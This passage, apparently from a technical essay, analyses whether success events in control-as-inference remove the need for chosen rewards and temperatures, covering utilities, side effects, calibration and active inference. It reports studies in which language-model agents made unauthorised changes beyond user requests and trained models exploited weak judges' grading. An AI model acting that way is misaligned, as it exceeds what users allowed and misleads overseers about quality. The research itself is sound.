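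The sceptic doesn't need targets, however. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains that any option is as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and that the chance of winning that gamble equals the option's expected utility. For example, delivering only the letters is as good as an 80% chance of a perfect day. Any bounded utility can therefore be the probability of an abstract yes/no event. This is close to Fu and colleagues' concession that any reward can count as the log-probability of some event.

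This result supports only part of the sceptical view. It shows that every success event corresponds to a reward and that every bounded reward corresponds to some event, but not that anyone could check whether the event corresponding to a given reward has occurred.

### Where the judgements can sit

Even without a written reward, preferences can enter in several places. For each place, the following table shows what we could determine from records and what remains a choice.

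| Part of the model | What records could settle | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the event | How far off-centre the robot can stop and still charge | Whether charging at half speed counts as success |
| Density model | How often the robot ends up in each place it actually reaches | How the density falls off where there are no data |
| Time prior | How often batteries fail, or when someone unplugs the dock | How much delay matters if nothing ends the run |
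| Action prior | What an earlier policy did | Which policy to start from, and what counts as one action |
| Success examples | Whether each example really was a success | Which kinds of success to show |

The boundary often mixes facts with preferences in a single number. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* objects that the usual "catch-all" tolerance around a goal hides different sources of error. If the contacts work up to 5 mm off-centre and the camera can be wrong by 3 mm, an engineer might set the tolerance at 8 mm. Only the 5 mm defines the success event. The other 3 mm allows for error in the evidence for it, so a better camera should change the tolerance without changing what counts as success.

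Much of the guidance in Rudner and colleagues' experiments came from the shape of the density model, although nobody has a reason to defend that shape as a preference.

A uniform action prior depends on how the designer lists the actions, so it isn't neutral. With one long route and one short one, conditioning on arrival gave the long route a 60% probability. If the designer lists the short route twice, once for each side of the corridor, the routes are the same, but the short route now gets two thirds of the prior probability and 57% after conditioning. Removing this effect takes repeated rounds of conditioning.

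Success examples can set a standard without anyone stating it. One person might photograph only spotless rooms, and another might include rooms that people have been living in. Every photograph in both collections may show a clean room, but the robot will have to clean more thoroughly before a classifier trained on the first collection labels its room clean.

### What one event leaves out

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, show how coarse a goal is with a familiar planning problem in which a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them quickly or slowly, get good ones or bad ones, or slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, so a plan designed only to get bananas can be a poor one. But if the goal is the only standard, there is nothing wrong with that plan.

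Haddawy and Hanks give examples of everyday requests that a single goal cannot express. Someone who asks for three library books would still like two if the third is out on loan. Someone who wants a job done by noon may accept a small delay. Someone who sends a driver on errands may also want to save fuel. Degrees of failure also matter, since a robot that stops a metre from its dock is easier to rescue than one that has fallen down the stairs.

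The bare event implies a strong preference for success, which is clearest when actions have costs. Freire and Delgado's (2017) *GUBS* gives the example of a person who wants to cross a river that ends in a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres away is certain to get them across, while swimming from a nearer point carries some risk of drowning. A planner that maximises the chance of crossing, and considers cost only to break ties, always chooses the bridge, even if the swim is almost perfectly safe.

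Freire and Delgado instead add a fixed utility K for reaching the goal to a utility for cost. If the cost utility can vary by at most 1, they prove that a less reliable plan can win only if

its chance of success / the more reliable plan's chance of success > K / (1 + K)

If K is above 89, a plan that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 is therefore certain to beat one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. For the robot's two routes, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, a K above 2 guarantees that the long route is chosen, whatever the steps cost. Maximising the probability of the event alone corresponds to an infinitely large K, so a designer who leaves out K is still making the trade-off, by giving cost no weight.

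Side effects are a practical problem for AI agents that can change things. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change a model made with a list of changes the user had authorised. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked to answer a customer.

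That figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The right response to those was to ask a question, so they had no goal conditions and every run on them counted as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had similar success rates but differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%.

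Training on outcomes alone gives an agent no reason to avoid such effects. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that didn't affect whether the task succeeded, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Models rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When Li and Shi subtracted a penalty λ for each violation and added a credit for compliant actions, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high.

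In a test with real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The models solved only about one task in ten with or without it, so this test gives little evidence of how much the rules reduce success. A penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced success to zero on every training run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The method therefore needs both signals and a weight between them, λ. A program can check for violations, but the designer chooses λ, just as designers of ordinary rewards choose how much each penalty counts.

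### Joint events and goal distributions

A designer can try to avoid that weight by choosing a stricter event, such as "the agent finishes the task and changes nothing else". In the office tests, 89.2% of runs met the goal, but 11.4% of all runs met it while also making an unauthorised change, so the stricter event occurred in 77.8%.

The joint event still sets a fixed trade-off between completing the task and avoiding unauthorised changes. Gemini 3 Flash achieved it in 85.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81.1%, which puts Flash ahead. But Flash also made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of runs, compared with 5.5% for Pro. If a clean success scores 1, a harmless failure 0 and any run with an unauthorised change −1, Pro leads with an average of 0.76 to Flash's 0.73. The two models tie when the penalty for an unauthorised change is about 0.64, and Pro leads at any higher penalty.

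An event defined only by these three results cannot rank the harmful run below the harmless failure and the clean success above both, because an event has only two values. Changing the scale from −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0.5 and 1 would turn the averages into probabilities, but a harmless failure would then have to count as a success half the time. A coin toss could decide which harmless failures count, but the event would then be partly invented.

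A joint event also needs a description of what must not happen. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people often cannot anticipate an agent's side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, before it attempts the task. The system it describes therefore separately checks the whole run for unrequested effects. The office benchmark lists what the user permits instead of every possible harm. Somebody still has to write that list, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its version as an auditable default rather than the one correct boundary. In some offices, a request to answer a customer might well include permission to update the ticket.

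More complicated events can express some trade-offs. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, a buyer considers a house worthwhile if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good enough. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares such combinations to the ways a machine can fail, where some parts must all work and others can substitute for one another. Suppose the three conditions hold for 50%, 60% and 70% of houses, respectively. If they are independent, 71% of houses are worthwhile. If every house in a good location also has good facilities, and price is still independent of both, the figure is 80%. Records of houses can show how often the conditions occur together, but the buyer has to decide whether a low price makes up for a bad location.

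To represent degrees of success, *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* replaces the set of acceptable states with a probability distribution over them. The robot plans so that its predicted final position comes close to this goal distribution. In one of the paper's tests, a robot intercepts a moving target. The spread of the goal distribution reflects how well the robot knows where the target will be, and new sensor readings correct it. A designer can also add spread around a known point to set how much near misses matter, but sensor readings won't correct spread chosen for that purpose.

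Choosing a measure of closeness to the goal distribution also means choosing which behaviour to prefer. Suppose the goal distribution puts 70% on one dock and 30% on another. A robot that minimises the KL divergence of its final position from this distribution goes to the first dock 70% of the time. If it minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(goal probability), it always goes to the first. The paper's framework allows either measure.

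### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, has no optimality variable and is meant to work without rewards. An agent has a model of what it will observe, biased towards the observations it prefers, and chooses plans that should bring its observations into line with that model. The robot would "expect" to find itself at the dock and act to make that true.

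In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare active inference with the optimality variable used in control as inference. Control as inference encodes value in a likelihood, while active inference encodes it in the prior over observations. When they moved the bias in active inference to the likelihood and assumed that the agent can see the state, the objective became exactly that of control as inference.

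Where value is encoded can still affect behaviour. Active inference puts value in the prior, and its objective then includes expected information gain, so the agent looks for observations that reduce its uncertainty. Under control as inference, the agent explores only by keeping its actions random. But active inference no longer cleanly separates what the agent believes will happen from what it wants to happen, which Millidge and colleagues describe as a lost degree of freedom.

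Someone has to supply the preferred observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had given "hardly any attention" to how to specify them, and that work in reinforcement-learning environments commonly uses the reward signal as the preferred observation. In a small grid world, they tested four kinds of preference that differed in how strongly the agent preferred its goal and whether it also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about the effects of their actions.

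*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) puts a reward directly into the prior. Its agents decide how much to invest with partners who may cooperate or defect. Their prior over payoffs is proportional to exp(payoff / τ), so the payoff serves as the reward and τ as a temperature. Payoffs run from 5 to 12.5. The prior makes the highest payoff about 1,800 times as probable as the lowest at τ = 1, but only 4.5 times as probable at τ = 5.

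The preferred distribution differs from an ordinary prediction in how the agent treats contrary evidence. If a robot reaches its dock less often than it predicted, it should lower its prediction. If it instead prefers to reach the dock at that rate, it should keep the preference and change its behaviour. Calling the preference a prior doesn't make it testable, because it only works as a goal if the agent doesn't revise it to fit the data.

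### When the update really is a posterior

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when a reward-driven change of policy is literally an application of Bayes' rule. The usual update multiplies the old probability of an action x in a context y by exp(α × [reward + later value]) and normalises. (Here α multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of a temperature.) In general the result only looks like a posterior. Ortega requires more: there has to be a variable z, in the same joint distribution as x and y, such that the new probability equals P(x | y, z). It follows that

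α × [reward of x + value after x − value before x] = log( P(x | y, z) / P(x | y) )

The right-hand side measures how much learning z raises or lowers the probability of x. The rewards can no longer be chosen freely, because they have to agree with probabilities already in the joint distribution.

Conditioning on arrival raises the probability of the robot's long route from 50% to 60% and lowers that of the short route from 50% to 40%. The log-ratios of posterior to prior are 0.182 and −0.223, which differ by 0.405, the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.6. With α at 1 and no later values to add, the rewards for the two routes must also differ by 0.405. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the posterior unchanged, so Ortega concludes that a posterior determines rewards only up to a baseline for each context.

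As a result, a policy cannot show how reliable the robot is. Arrival rates of 0.3 and 0.2 have the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.6, so both pairs lead to choice probabilities of 60% and 40%. Someone who sees only the robot's choices can't distinguish these cases from each other or from an optimality variable with the same ratio. Ortega notes that determining the absolute probabilities requires outside calibration, which a log of trips can provide for arrival at a dock.

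Ortega also considers agents whose values depend only on what they know, not on the order in which they learned it. For such agents, a designer cannot independently set the rewards for choosing a route given arrival and the rewards for predicting arrival given the route.

Requiring a single joint distribution constrains the policy only if z is a particular variable. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, variational control chose the safe action about 95% of the time. That policy is the posterior for an invented variable with probability 0.4 under the safe action and 0.02 under the gamble, but it isn't the posterior for success, because the gamble succeeds slightly more than half the time. A sceptic can always construct an event to fit a policy, but most policies don't fit if z has to be the event that the camera over the dock records.

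### What a checkable judgement is worth

A defender of success events can accept every equation above. The equivalence between utilities and targets concerns which options rank highest, not how people discover mistakes. Suppose a designer assigns a utility of 0.71 to a half-charged battery. A colleague who thinks the right number is 0.5 can argue for it but has no record to check. If the number instead stands for the share of jobs that a half-charged robot can finish, and the log shows that it finished 50 out of 100, the colleague was right. The judgement has moved from the designer's preferences to a claim about jobs, and checking that claim revealed an error that the utility function would have hidden.

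Bordley and LiCalzi make a similar case for groups. In their example, executives disagree about the lowest acceptable profit, with one putting it between 8% and 12% and another between 10% and 14%. Each can ask what makes the other's figure necessary. If the board finds that everyone wants the firm to prosper in the long run, part of the dispute becomes a question about what prosperity requires, which evidence can help answer. Bordley and LiCalzi think groups can sometimes discuss how one target affects another much more easily than they can settle disagreements over values.

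The choices that remain also become easier to inspect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states which changes count as authorised, so it could have people audit that boundary and could recalculate its results under more permissive rules. A reader who disagrees with the default can see how much the results depend on it. If a single reward mixed completion, permission and cost, the reader would first have to work out which part of the number to dispute.

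This reply has limits. Bordley and LiCalzi distinguish groups that share a target from groups whose members each have their own, and in the second case more evidence may not bring agreement. A designer may also choose an event because it is easy to check, and neglect things that matter more. For something as simple as arrival at a dock, using the event has little advantage over giving a reward of 1 for being there. The advantage is larger when nobody can write the success condition as a formula, as with a clean room or a satisfied customer, because people can still compare a model's predictions with what they find.

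The sceptical view is therefore right that a success event implies a reward, and that some of the choices in the table are really preferences. But it would be wrong to treat all of them as equally arbitrary, because a battery's failure rate and a camera's error are facts that don't depend on who chooses the goal.

Two of the remaining disputes depend on evidence. The first is whether probabilities measured from real successes determine how strongly an agent should prefer one action to another, or whether the designer must still choose a number such as the temperature. The second is whether a success signal that is accurate on ordinary attempts stays accurate once an agent trains to maximise it.

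## Whether a free scale remains: reward temperature and calibrated probabilities

Doubling every reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises its average reward, but it does change an inferred policy. The inferred policy depends on exp(reward / temperature), so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, and nothing in the task determines which temperature is right.

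A success probability can't be rescaled freely. If a robot's log shows that it reached its dock on 90 of every 100 trips, halving that figure would contradict the log. This is why Russo treated the lack of a temperature in conditioning on recorded success as a basic difference from weighting actions by exponentiated values.

### Two routes and two limits

In the earlier robot example, the long route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the short route with probability 0.6. If we ignore time and give both routes equal prior probability, conditioning on real success gives the long route a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

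Now suppose a designer starts from a reward of 0 for success and −1 for failure. (Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same answers, because a constant offset cancels.) At a temperature of α, exact conditioning on optimality gives the routes the weights

0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−1/α) and 0.6 + 0.4 × exp(−1/α)

while variational control, which averages the rewards first, gives them

exp(−0.1/α) and exp(−0.4/α).

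The table shows the resulting probability of the long route.

| Temperature | Exact conditioning on optimality | Variational control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.953 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

At high temperatures the two methods agree, because the reward hardly matters. At low temperatures they approach different limits. As the temperature falls, exp(−1/α) tends to zero, so under exact conditioning a failure almost never counts as optimal, while a success always does. In the limit, the invented variable is the same as the success event, so exact conditioning gives the same 60% as conditioning on real success, and no temperature gives a higher value.

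The values behind the policies show the same thing. In Rawat's exact recursion, the value of an action is α times the logarithm of an average of exponentials. At a temperature of 0.1, this gives −0.011 for the long route and −0.051 for the short one. The gap shrinks in proportion to the temperature, so dividing it by the temperature always leaves about log 1.5. Under variational control, the gap stays at 0.3, the difference between the average rewards, so dividing it by a small enough temperature makes the preference as strong as the designer likes.

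The robot succeeds on 78% of trips if it takes the long route 60% of the time, 89% if it takes it 95.3% of the time, and 90% if it always takes it. The 60% answer, the one without a free number, therefore fails most often.

### Ways for a scale to return

A designer who wants a stronger preference can condition on a different real event. Suppose the robot has to choose one route for its next ten trips, and its owner needs all ten to succeed. If the trips are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 on the long route and 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 on the other. Conditioning on ten successes then gives the long route a probability of 98.3%.

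Ten successful trips in a row is an observable event, but the 98.3% depends on a single choice governing all ten. If the robot can choose again before each trip, conditioning on ten successes gives the long route 60% on every trip, as before. Sometimes the situation determines how many trips a choice covers, for instance when someone has to lay a cable along the route. Otherwise the designer picks the number, and picking ten has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.1 to the logarithm of the success probability.

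The result is the same 98.3% if the robot needs only one success but its model outputs each probability raised to the tenth power. A model that exaggerates the ratio between success rates therefore has the same effect as a low temperature, even if nobody chose one.

Overconfidence usually takes a different form, in which a classifier pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. If it triples the log-odds, success rates of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.015 and 0.0014, and the share of the better action rises from 67% to 92%. But the two routes' rates of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.999 and 0.771, and the long route's share falls from 60% to 56%, because both probabilities move towards 1 and the routes look more alike. Overconfidence therefore acts like a lower temperature when success is rare, but like a higher one when it is common.

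The width of a density model also sets the scale of the reward derived from it. Halving a Gaussian's width multiplies all differences in that reward by four. As with the Laplace model that Rudner and colleagues used, data can determine the width only for distances that the robot covers in a single step.

### Retraining as a change of temperature

Ten rounds of imitating successful trips also bring the probability of choosing the long route to 98.3%. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) work out when such rounds are equivalent to lowering a temperature in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*.

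They start from a fault they call incoherence, in which an agent treats its own later choice as random. The same fault made a robot avoid the room with two doors. In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest. The ridge path forks, with one branch leading quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. Both forest branches reach the finish more slowly, and a slow finish counts as success with probability 3/4. If the runner chooses randomly at the fork, the ridge succeeds half the time, so conditioning on success gives it a probability of only 40%. But a runner who conditions on success again at the fork will never take the branch into the chasm.

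Retraining the policy on its own conditioned actions corrects this. The ridge's probability is 47% after two rounds, 54% after three and 90% after ten. Karwowski and Douglas prove that when the transitions are deterministic, n rounds are equivalent to conditioning the original prior once with the temperature divided by n. This is because each round multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(reward), up to normalisation, so n rounds multiply it by exp(n × reward). They also relate this to sampling several attempts and keeping the best, so a designer can sharpen the policy either by training it for more rounds or by sampling more attempts each time it is used.

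Repeated retraining and lowering the temperature are not equivalent when transitions are random. In one counterexample, the two methods give an action probabilities of 25/61 and 7/17, which differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The difference is much larger for the robot's routes, where ten rounds of retraining give one route a probability of 98.3%, while exact conditioning at a tenth of the temperature gives it 60%. Ten rounds of retraining raise each route's average success rate to the tenth power. Lowering the temperature instead raises each outcome's score to the tenth power before averaging, which has no effect if success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

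No free scale remains if the environment is deterministic and a checker gives each trajectory a definite yes or no. Conditioning on success then removes all the failures in one round, so further rounds or lower temperatures change nothing. Language models with checked answers are close to this case. In practice they still make mistakes after a round because training doesn't reproduce the conditioned distribution exactly, so the number of rounds does matter for them.

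Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on toy problems. Still, the theorem means that it is too strong to say repeated training on successes has "no temperature", since the designer decides when to stop.

### How designers choose the number

Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm for maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The original paper, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), fixes the temperature and scales the reward instead, which has the same effect. It reports that the best reward scale varies between environments and was the only setting that needed tuning. If the scale is too small, the policy becomes nearly uniform and fails to exploit the reward.

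*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that a task with a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a multiplier roughly a hundred times larger than the other tasks did.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaces the fixed temperature with a target for the policy's entropy. The algorithm raises the temperature when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. If the designer doubles the reward, the temperature doubles and the policy stays the same, so the units of reward no longer matter. A limit on the KL divergence from an earlier policy works similarly, with the temperature as the multiplier that enforces the limit.

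The designer now has to choose the target entropy, which can be negative for a continuous distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule, minus one for each dimension of the action. If each dimension runs from −1 to 1, this is as uncertain as a uniform choice over about 18% of the range in each dimension. *Meta-SAC* (2020) lists the fixed temperatures and entropy targets in use for four simulated bodies. The temperature is 0.2 for three of them and 0.05 for the humanoid. The targets follow the rule and range from −3 for a one-legged hopper to −17 for the humanoid.

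Evidence on whether the rule removes the need for tuning is mixed. In *Learning to Walk*, essentially the same range of targets worked on every task. *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic* (2023), which uses a different kind of policy, tried targets from −2 to 1 on three tasks. Training failed on all three with a target of 1. Of the remaining targets, a higher one worked better for the hopper and lower ones worked better for the other two tasks.

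Entropy targets and KL limits also have a less obvious drawback, which is that they fix how strongly the policy prefers the better option, however small its advantage. Suppose the designer limits the KL divergence from equal priors to 0.1. The robot then takes the long route 72% of the time, and it would do the same if the success rates were 0.9 and 0.89. Conditioning on success ties the strength of the preference to the difference in success rates, so the robot would take the better route 60% of the time in the first case and 50.3% in the second.

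### A temperature that measures ignorance

O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the temperature has a right value, or at least a right schedule, which depends on what the agent doesn't yet know about its environment. Their proposal, K-learning, keeps the exponential but applies it to an action's true long-run value. Since the agent doesn't know that value, it averages the exponential over its beliefs.

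This changes the result in the 100-action problem, where the standard method rarely tries the uncertain second action, and even less often at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 1, averaging the exponentials of that action's two possible rewards, 2 and −2, gives a weight of 3.8, compared with 2.7 for a certain reward of 1. The agent then picks the second action 1.4% of the time at a temperature of 1, 43% at 0.2 and 99% at 0.1.

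The calculation is as optimistic as exact conditioning on random dynamics. Optimism can't change how a coin lands, but it is useful here because the agent can find out whether an unknown action's reward is 2 by trying it once.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by how much reward they lose on average compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. The best possible agent without that knowledge loses 1.5, and K-learning loses at most 2.2. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, loses 2. The standard method's loss grows in proportion to the number of actions even at its best temperature, which is infinitely high and makes it choose actions at random.

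An earlier paper on K-learning, *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), gives the temperature for episode t explicitly:

temperature = √[(σ² + L²) × A × X × (1 + log t) / (4 × t × L × log A)]

A is the number of actions, X the number of states, L the length of an episode and σ a measure of the noise in the rewards. The formula has no term for how strongly the designer prefers success. The temperature falls by a factor of about seven between the 100th episode and the 10,000th. The paper proves a bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning.

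Tarbouriech and colleagues go further and give each state and action its own temperature. Let P be the probability that the best policy visits a given state and takes a given action there, and let σ now be the agent's uncertainty about the reward. Their bound on the expected reward is tightest when the temperature is

σ / √(−2 log P).

Doubling every reward doubles σ and therefore the temperature, so the policy doesn't change. In a chain of states with an unknown reward at the end, the resulting algorithm goes straight to the end on its first attempt, as an ideal agent would.

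Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, presents the standard exponential model but notes that the model doesn't address uncertainty about the environment, and that doing so requires extra machinery. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a variable for whether the agent is uncertain. Optimality then depends on how much there is to learn if the agent is uncertain, and on the estimated reward otherwise.

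On this account, the temperature should fall to zero as the agent learns. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) points out that when no uncertainty is left, taking the temperature to zero gives the ordinary problem of maximising reward. An agent that knew the routes' success rates were 0.9 and 0.6 would always take the long route. This is an argument against choosing a temperature by taste, and equally against treating 60% as the right answer because the success frequencies determine it. The designer still chooses the agent's initial beliefs, but data gradually override them.

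### The curve from reward to probability

The designer of an optimality variable also chooses the link function, the curve that turns reward into a probability. Piray's tests on slot machines with drifting, noisy payouts show how much the link function can matter. The table gives the reward lost relative to the best choices in all three settings Piray tested, each with four machines.

| What differs between the machines | Logistic curve | Exponential curve | Never exploring |
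|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise | 39 | 164 | 59 |
| Mainly noise | 74 | 197 | 85 |
| Mainly drift | 103 | 551 | 323 |

In every setting, the exponential version does worse than not exploring, and it does worst where payouts drift most. Part of the problem is the size of its exploration bonus, which is 20 times the variance of the agent's estimate. With a variance of 26, the bonus is 520, compared with about 3 for the logistic version on one of the low-noise machines.

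The exponential bonus is proportional to a variance, which has the wrong units to be added to a payout. Recording payouts in cents instead of dollars would multiply the payouts by 100 and the bonus by 10,000, so the agent would explore far more for no good reason. The logistic curve also depends on whether one unit of reward is a cent or a dollar, but when uncertainty is large, its bonus approaches 0.8 standard deviations of the estimate in whatever units the designer uses. A bounded curve can therefore remove much of the dependence on scale, at least where exploration matters most.

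Piray's bonus also contains a multiplier, which the derivation suggests should be one half. Values from 0.25 to 1 gave losses between 103 and 132 in the setting with the most drift, a much smaller effect than the choice of curve had.

Some methods also use the probability that O = 0, to move the policy away from bad actions. *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (2024) does this with an exponential likelihood, under which optimality is ambiguous when the inverse temperature is small and nearly deterministic when it is large. Adding a constant to every reward is then no longer harmless. At a temperature of 1, average rewards of −0.1 and −0.4 give the routes probabilities of 0.095 and 0.330 of being non-optimal, a ratio of 3.5. Lowering both rewards by 1 gives 0.667 and 0.753, a ratio of 1.1. With a real event, the probability of failure is one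 minus the probability of success, and there is no offset to choose.

### How well calibrated the probabilities are

The argument for success events assumes that the agent's probabilities match real frequencies, which learned models don't guarantee. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured this match during training, while the model keeps changing the answers that a judge assesses.

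Their judge is a language model with about 27 billion parameters, built by the company they work for. It reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. Then they correct the probability p:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds of p + b

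The slope a acts as an inverse temperature, since it makes all the judge's probabilities more or less extreme, but it can be fitted to data instead of chosen by hand. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept them fixed. About a hundred labels would have been nearly enough.

Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters using the corrected probability as the reward raised its accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the reference answers. Random rewards gave a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

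On 25,600 answers that the model produced during training, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 7.4 percentage points. With the same correction, the gap was 14.1 points for a judge that was based on the same underlying model and used its next-word probabilities. So calibration can persist after a moderate change in the policy, but this depends on how the designer obtains a probability from the model.

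The judge was less well calibrated on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. The effect on the preferences depends on the form of the error, which can't be determined from the average. If the judge overstated every probability by the same factor, the error would cancel in Bayes' rule. If it added 0.11 to every probability, two answers with true chances of 0.3 and 0.1 would get 0.41 and 0.21, and the better answer's share would fall from 75% to 66%, as if the temperature had risen.

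Agnihotri and Kapoor also argue that calibration makes training with a KL penalty a principled Bayesian update. That holds if the reward is the logarithm of the probability and the penalty has a weight of 1. They used the probability itself as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.001. If two answers' probabilities of being correct differ by 0.1, the ideal policy under that objective multiplies the odds of giving the likelier one over the other by e¹⁰⁰. Training for 100 steps falls far short of that, so even with calibrated probabilities, how strongly the model came to prefer answers likely to be correct depended on the learning rate and number of steps, which the designers chose.

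In robotics the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. The RoboJev success detector was much less well calibrated in unfamiliar laboratories. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and concludes that learned judges depend on generalising beyond the data used to train and validate them. One method it describes attaches a margin of error to each prediction, based on the predictor's errors on a separate set of runs with known outcomes. The margin is trustworthy only if later runs resemble those, and a policy that has learned something new may produce runs that don't.

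Training on checked answers can also make a model's confidence in its answers less reliable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during such training, and the model became more confident even when it was wrong. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the general pattern as a sharpening of the model's output that can raise accuracy but worsen calibration, and recommends reporting calibration error alongside accuracy.

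If more training acts like a lower temperature, it should sharpen the policy. A policy that takes the long route 98% of the time doesn't succeed 98% of the time, so anyone who treats how often it takes that route as its success rate will be overconfident.

A designer can directly reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model gives an answer and a probability that it is right, and receives a reward for both. The reward for the probability uses a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives the best average score for reporting the true probability. If an answer is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.3. A reward for correctness alone is the same for both reports, and it encourages the model to guess when it is unsure.

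### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Recorded outcomes alone can settle one part of the dispute. An experimenter can choose random actions in states that the trained policy reaches, count the successes, and plot the logarithm of the observed success rate against the logarithm of the predicted one. If the points lie on a line with a slope of 1, the model predicts the ratios between success rates correctly and has no hidden temperature. If the predictions are the tenth power of the real rates, the slope will be 0.1.

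A second test would take a model that passes the first test, raise its probabilities to various powers, and train policies with each version on many tasks. If the same power worked best on every task, designers would have nothing left to tune. If the best power varied as widely as the reward multipliers for soft actor-critic, they would still be choosing a temperature, even with perfect probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor's controlled comparison comes closest to this test, but it used one recipe with a single penalty weight.

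Neither test can show that a robot ought to take the long route 60% of the time. Frequencies determine the result of Bayes' rule, but an owner who knows them and cares only about arrivals should send the robot by the long route every time, whatever the scale of the reward. The owner would need some other reason to keep using the short route, such as doubt about the success rates or a wish to stay close to an earlier policy. More trips will reduce the doubt, but the designer has to choose how close to stay to the earlier policy.

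## Whether a success signal stays reliable when it is optimised

A robot training to reach its dock learns from a detector, made up of a camera and some software, that reports when it has arrived. Training strengthens whatever behaviour makes the detector report an arrival, whether or not the robot has reached the dock. A detector that was right about ordinary attempts may therefore be wrong about the attempts that training produces.

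### Outcome, event and report

Suppose a robot's owner wants its battery charged, the designer defines success as being at the dock, and a camera-based detector reports "docked" or "not docked". If dirt on the contacts blocks the current, the success event occurs but the battery doesn't charge. If the camera mistakes a robot parked beside the dock for a docked one, the detector reports a success event that didn't occur. A better camera would correct the false report, but it wouldn't fix the charging problem caused by the dirty contacts.

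The same mistake can count as a detector error or as a poor choice of success event, depending on how the designer defines success. Suppose a program passes its tests and then crashes in use. If success means "works as specified", the tests are a detector that gave a false positive. If it means "passes these tests", the success signal was correct and the designer chose a poor event. A designer can make any detector infallible by defining success as whatever it accepts, but this doesn't stop the program from crashing for its users.

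*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers. In one study, models were trained to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not really meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubrics had probably left out much of what makes an answer good.

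### What training does to false successes

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and its detector accepts every success and 2% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 50 successes and 19 failures. It classifies 98.1% of the attempts correctly, but about 28% of those it accepts are failures.

If the agent imitates the accepted attempts, the result depends on which of them it can repeat. The table shows the share of accepted attempts that are false successes.

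| What the agent can repeat | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the real successes | 28% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Both real and false successes | 28% | 28% | 28% |
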